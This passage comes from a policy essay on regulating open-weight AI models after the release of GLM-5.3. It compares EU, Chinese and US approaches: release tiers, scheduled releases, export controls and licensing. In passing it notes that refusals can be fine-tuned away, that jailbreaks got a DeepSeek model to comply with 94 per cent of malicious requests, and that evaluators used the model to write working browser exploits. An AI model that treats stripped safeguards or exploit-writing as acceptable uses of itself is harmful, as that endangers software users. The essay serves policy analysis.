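The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, 12 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

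After a model's weights are published, the developer can "withdraw" it only by taking down the official files and closing its own hosted service. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute. Stripping out refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it does not become the provider. The Act therefore protects Europeans from a dangerous open-weight model mainly by giving the developer a reason to test it before release. That reason is weaker for a developer that has little business in Europe to lose.

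### China

China's main rules on generative AI have been in force since August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and they do not treat publishing weights as a separate step. They were written for products like Z.ai's public services, but it is much less clear whether they cover the files Z.ai put on Hugging Face.

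China's 2021 rules on software flaws more directly affect what Z.ai could do during its delay. They forbid anyone who finds an undisclosed flaw from giving the details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. Z.ai could report a flaw to an affected project's foreign maintainers, but probably could not show its unpublished findings to an evaluator in London. Suppliers covered by the rules must tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days, and the rules encourage finders to report flaws to the ministry too. The Chinese state may therefore learn of some flaws before users can fix them.

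Beijing could soon become stricter for other reasons. It is considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's answer

The argument over new American rules intensified in July, with Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", in which companies including Microsoft, Meta and IBM asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Global Times reported two dozen signatories. A later Lawfare article reported more than 230 backers besides Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, presumably because others had joined.

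Their case rests on competition and defence. Anyone with servers can host an open model, which pushes prices down, and defenders can run it when a provider's filters would block their work. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues that a healthy mix of open and closed models lets defensive tools spread widely. It favours dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims, and it expects more from the companies that provide access to models.

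Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. This is narrower than a ban, since a developer could still publish a model that passed. He has also suggested that Chinese models break American rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made such accusations against Moonshot, saying that it illegally acquired advanced Nvidia chips and built Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, in this case those of Anthropic's Fable. Controls on chips and distillation would be meant to slow the development of dangerous open models without banning publication.

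Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who host their own models, Microsoft hosts models for customers, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Their evidence deserves more attention than their motives. The letter appeared before GLM-5.3, a downloadable model that Epoch AI has since used to produce six working attacks on Firefox. That result makes "premature" harder to defend. But a mandatory American review would not have applied to Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3 from China. Anthropic's proposal would reduce misuse most if the next dangerous open model comes from an American company, or if China adopts a similar review.

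### Release tiers

In a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel would let a developer release a model more widely as it showed the model to be safer. The developer could publish the weights only when the evidence supported that step.

If developers judged their own evidence, tiers would add little to what Thinking Machines already says it does. A regulator or an approved evaluator would be more credible, but would need staff who can repeat tests such as worst-case fine-tuning.

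Tiers alone don't set a deadline. Without a deadline, an overworked evaluator could hold back a harmless model for a year. If approval were automatic after 60 days, the same evaluator might let a dangerous model through. A fair compromise would be a fixed deadline with one extension, allowed only if the evaluator names the test it still has to finish.

Tiers would have made the release of GLM-5.3's weights depend on a condition instead of a date. Z.ai would have had to show what a downloader could do after removing the refusals and training the model further. It has published no such test, so the weights would probably have stayed private past 28 August. Hospitals and other defenders that cannot send their code to an outside server would also have had to wait. A foreign rival that didn't have to meet the same condition could then publish an equivalent model, which would make the condition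 pointless. The EU is best placed to impose such a condition on foreign developers because the AI Act already covers models they offer in Europe.

### Scheduled releases in return for an antitrust safe harbour

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, by contrast, worries that American companies publish too few good models. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without being accused of collusion. The institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories using the safe harbour be required in return to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

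Companies choose whether to join, evaluators decide whether a model passes, and the schedule sets the deadline. The schedule addresses a valid complaint that American open releases are too irregular for businesses to plan around. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American models.

The institute also points to weak safeguards in Chinese models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model, so open-weight models do not necessarily have weak defences. Better resistance to hijacking helps a hospital that runs an agent. It does much less to prevent criminal misuse, because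 criminals have no need to hijack agents they run themselves and can train refusals away.

A publication schedule can conflict with a safety test. Suppose a laboratory must publish a model by 1 March, and on 20 February evaluators find that modest fine-tuning lets it write working exploits. The laboratory can miss the date, publish an older model or dispute the finding. Publishing an older model seems best, if the agreement allows it, because businesses still get a model on time. The institute accepts that the range of models strong enough to compete but safe enough to publish may be narrow.

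The trade would not have changed GLM-5.3's two weeks, because Z.ai was not among the companies asking Congress for this protection. For an American developer with a similar model, it would move the evaluation ahead of the promised date. If a full assessment takes 22 days, evaluators would need the final weights by 7 February for a release on 1 March. The developer could still run a hosted preview during those weeks.

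### Export controls at selected points

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Possible chokepoints are steps that depend on a scarce resource or on a company that a government can regulate.

Restricting chips is the earliest such step. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule targeting a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centres. Congress was considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Such measures take effect months or years before a model exists. They might have made GLM-5.3 weaker or later, but nobody can use them to extend a two-week delay to six weeks.

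Rules can also cover hosting, which happens after the weights are published. The Lawfare article that counted the letter's backers describes a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions an option. Hosting rules could deter some misuse. Epoch AI ran its Firefox attacks through hosting companies, and none of them blocked the requests. The rules would barely affect a criminal with enough hardware or a foreign host, but a small American security firm that can't afford a server for a model of this size would lose its access.

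Controlling the weights is the worst option once they are published. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. It prefers to decide model by model.

Commerce makes the decision under any of these controls, and it can rely on evidence it does not disclose, as the June letter showed. A licence requirement also does not expire on its own. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after about three weeks, but the public could not tell from the first letter when that would happen.

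### Licensing with free-speech protections

A law requiring permission to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication in advance rather than punish it afterwards.

Lawyers disagree about whether weights count as speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights mainly give instructions to machines, whereas source code lets people express ideas to each other. An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that a law could restrict the transfer of dangerous weights because of what they do, regardless of anything they express. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that an outright ban on Chinese models could conflict with the First Amendment because they are freely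 available online. Instead of a ban, he and another analyst suggested discouraging government suppliers from using the models.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unsettled whether weights are speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. This is sensible, because a court that later found weights to be speech could otherwise strike down the whole system. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and to carry the burden of proof in court.

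Applying these rules to weights would give a licensing agency a deadline and require it to show evidence. Suppose the agency had 14 days, the length of Z.ai's delay. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 seven days after its launch, so the agency could probably establish in that time that a model writes exploits, but it could not complete a 22-day assessment. To get more time, it would have to persuade a judge that the early results pointed to serious danger. Classified benchmarks would be awkward evidence because a developer could hardly contest a test it was not allowed to see.

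The licensing system would still not stop foreign releases. If an American agency refused Z.ai a licence, Z.ai could upload the weights from Beijing. The agency might then order American sites to remove them, but the files would remain on ModelScope, and blocking Americans from downloading them there would raise the same constitutional question.

### What each proposal trades away

The table applies the four proposals to a model like GLM-5.3, with the same hacking ability and the same plan for a two-week delay.

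| Proposal | Misuse | Defenders' access | Competition | Independent scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release tiers | Could keep exploit-writing ability private the longest, if rivals follow the same standard | Self-hosting defenders wait for the evidence | Testing costs weigh most on small developers | Strong if outsiders judge the evidence |
| Scheduled releases | Screens American models only | More American models to self-host | More choice for users, but closer cooperation between leading laboratories | Required before each release |
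| Export controls | Can slow future models, but not copies already published | Hosting rules would hurt small security teams | Shields closed American models from cheap rivals | Weak if decisions stay secret |
| Licensing with speech protections | A short pause, longer only with a court's agreement | A short wait in most cases | Legal costs favour large companies | Courts can examine the government's evidence |

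For an American model, a short licensing review with a published result seems the best starting point. It would guarantee outsiders a chance to examine the model and give defenders a date to plan around. A court could extend the review when patches for serious flaws were nearly ready. The main weakness is that a rushed agency might approve a model it had barely tested. Requiring the developer to give testers the weights, not just hosted access, would help them use the time well.

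Only China could have directly imposed such a review on GLM-5.3. The European Commission could have threatened Z.ai's business in Europe, and the US government could have restricted its access to chips and American hosts. If China does limit overseas access to its best models, it could cut off much of the world's supply of strong open weights, and it might do so to protect a national advantage, without assessing whether each model is safe to publish.
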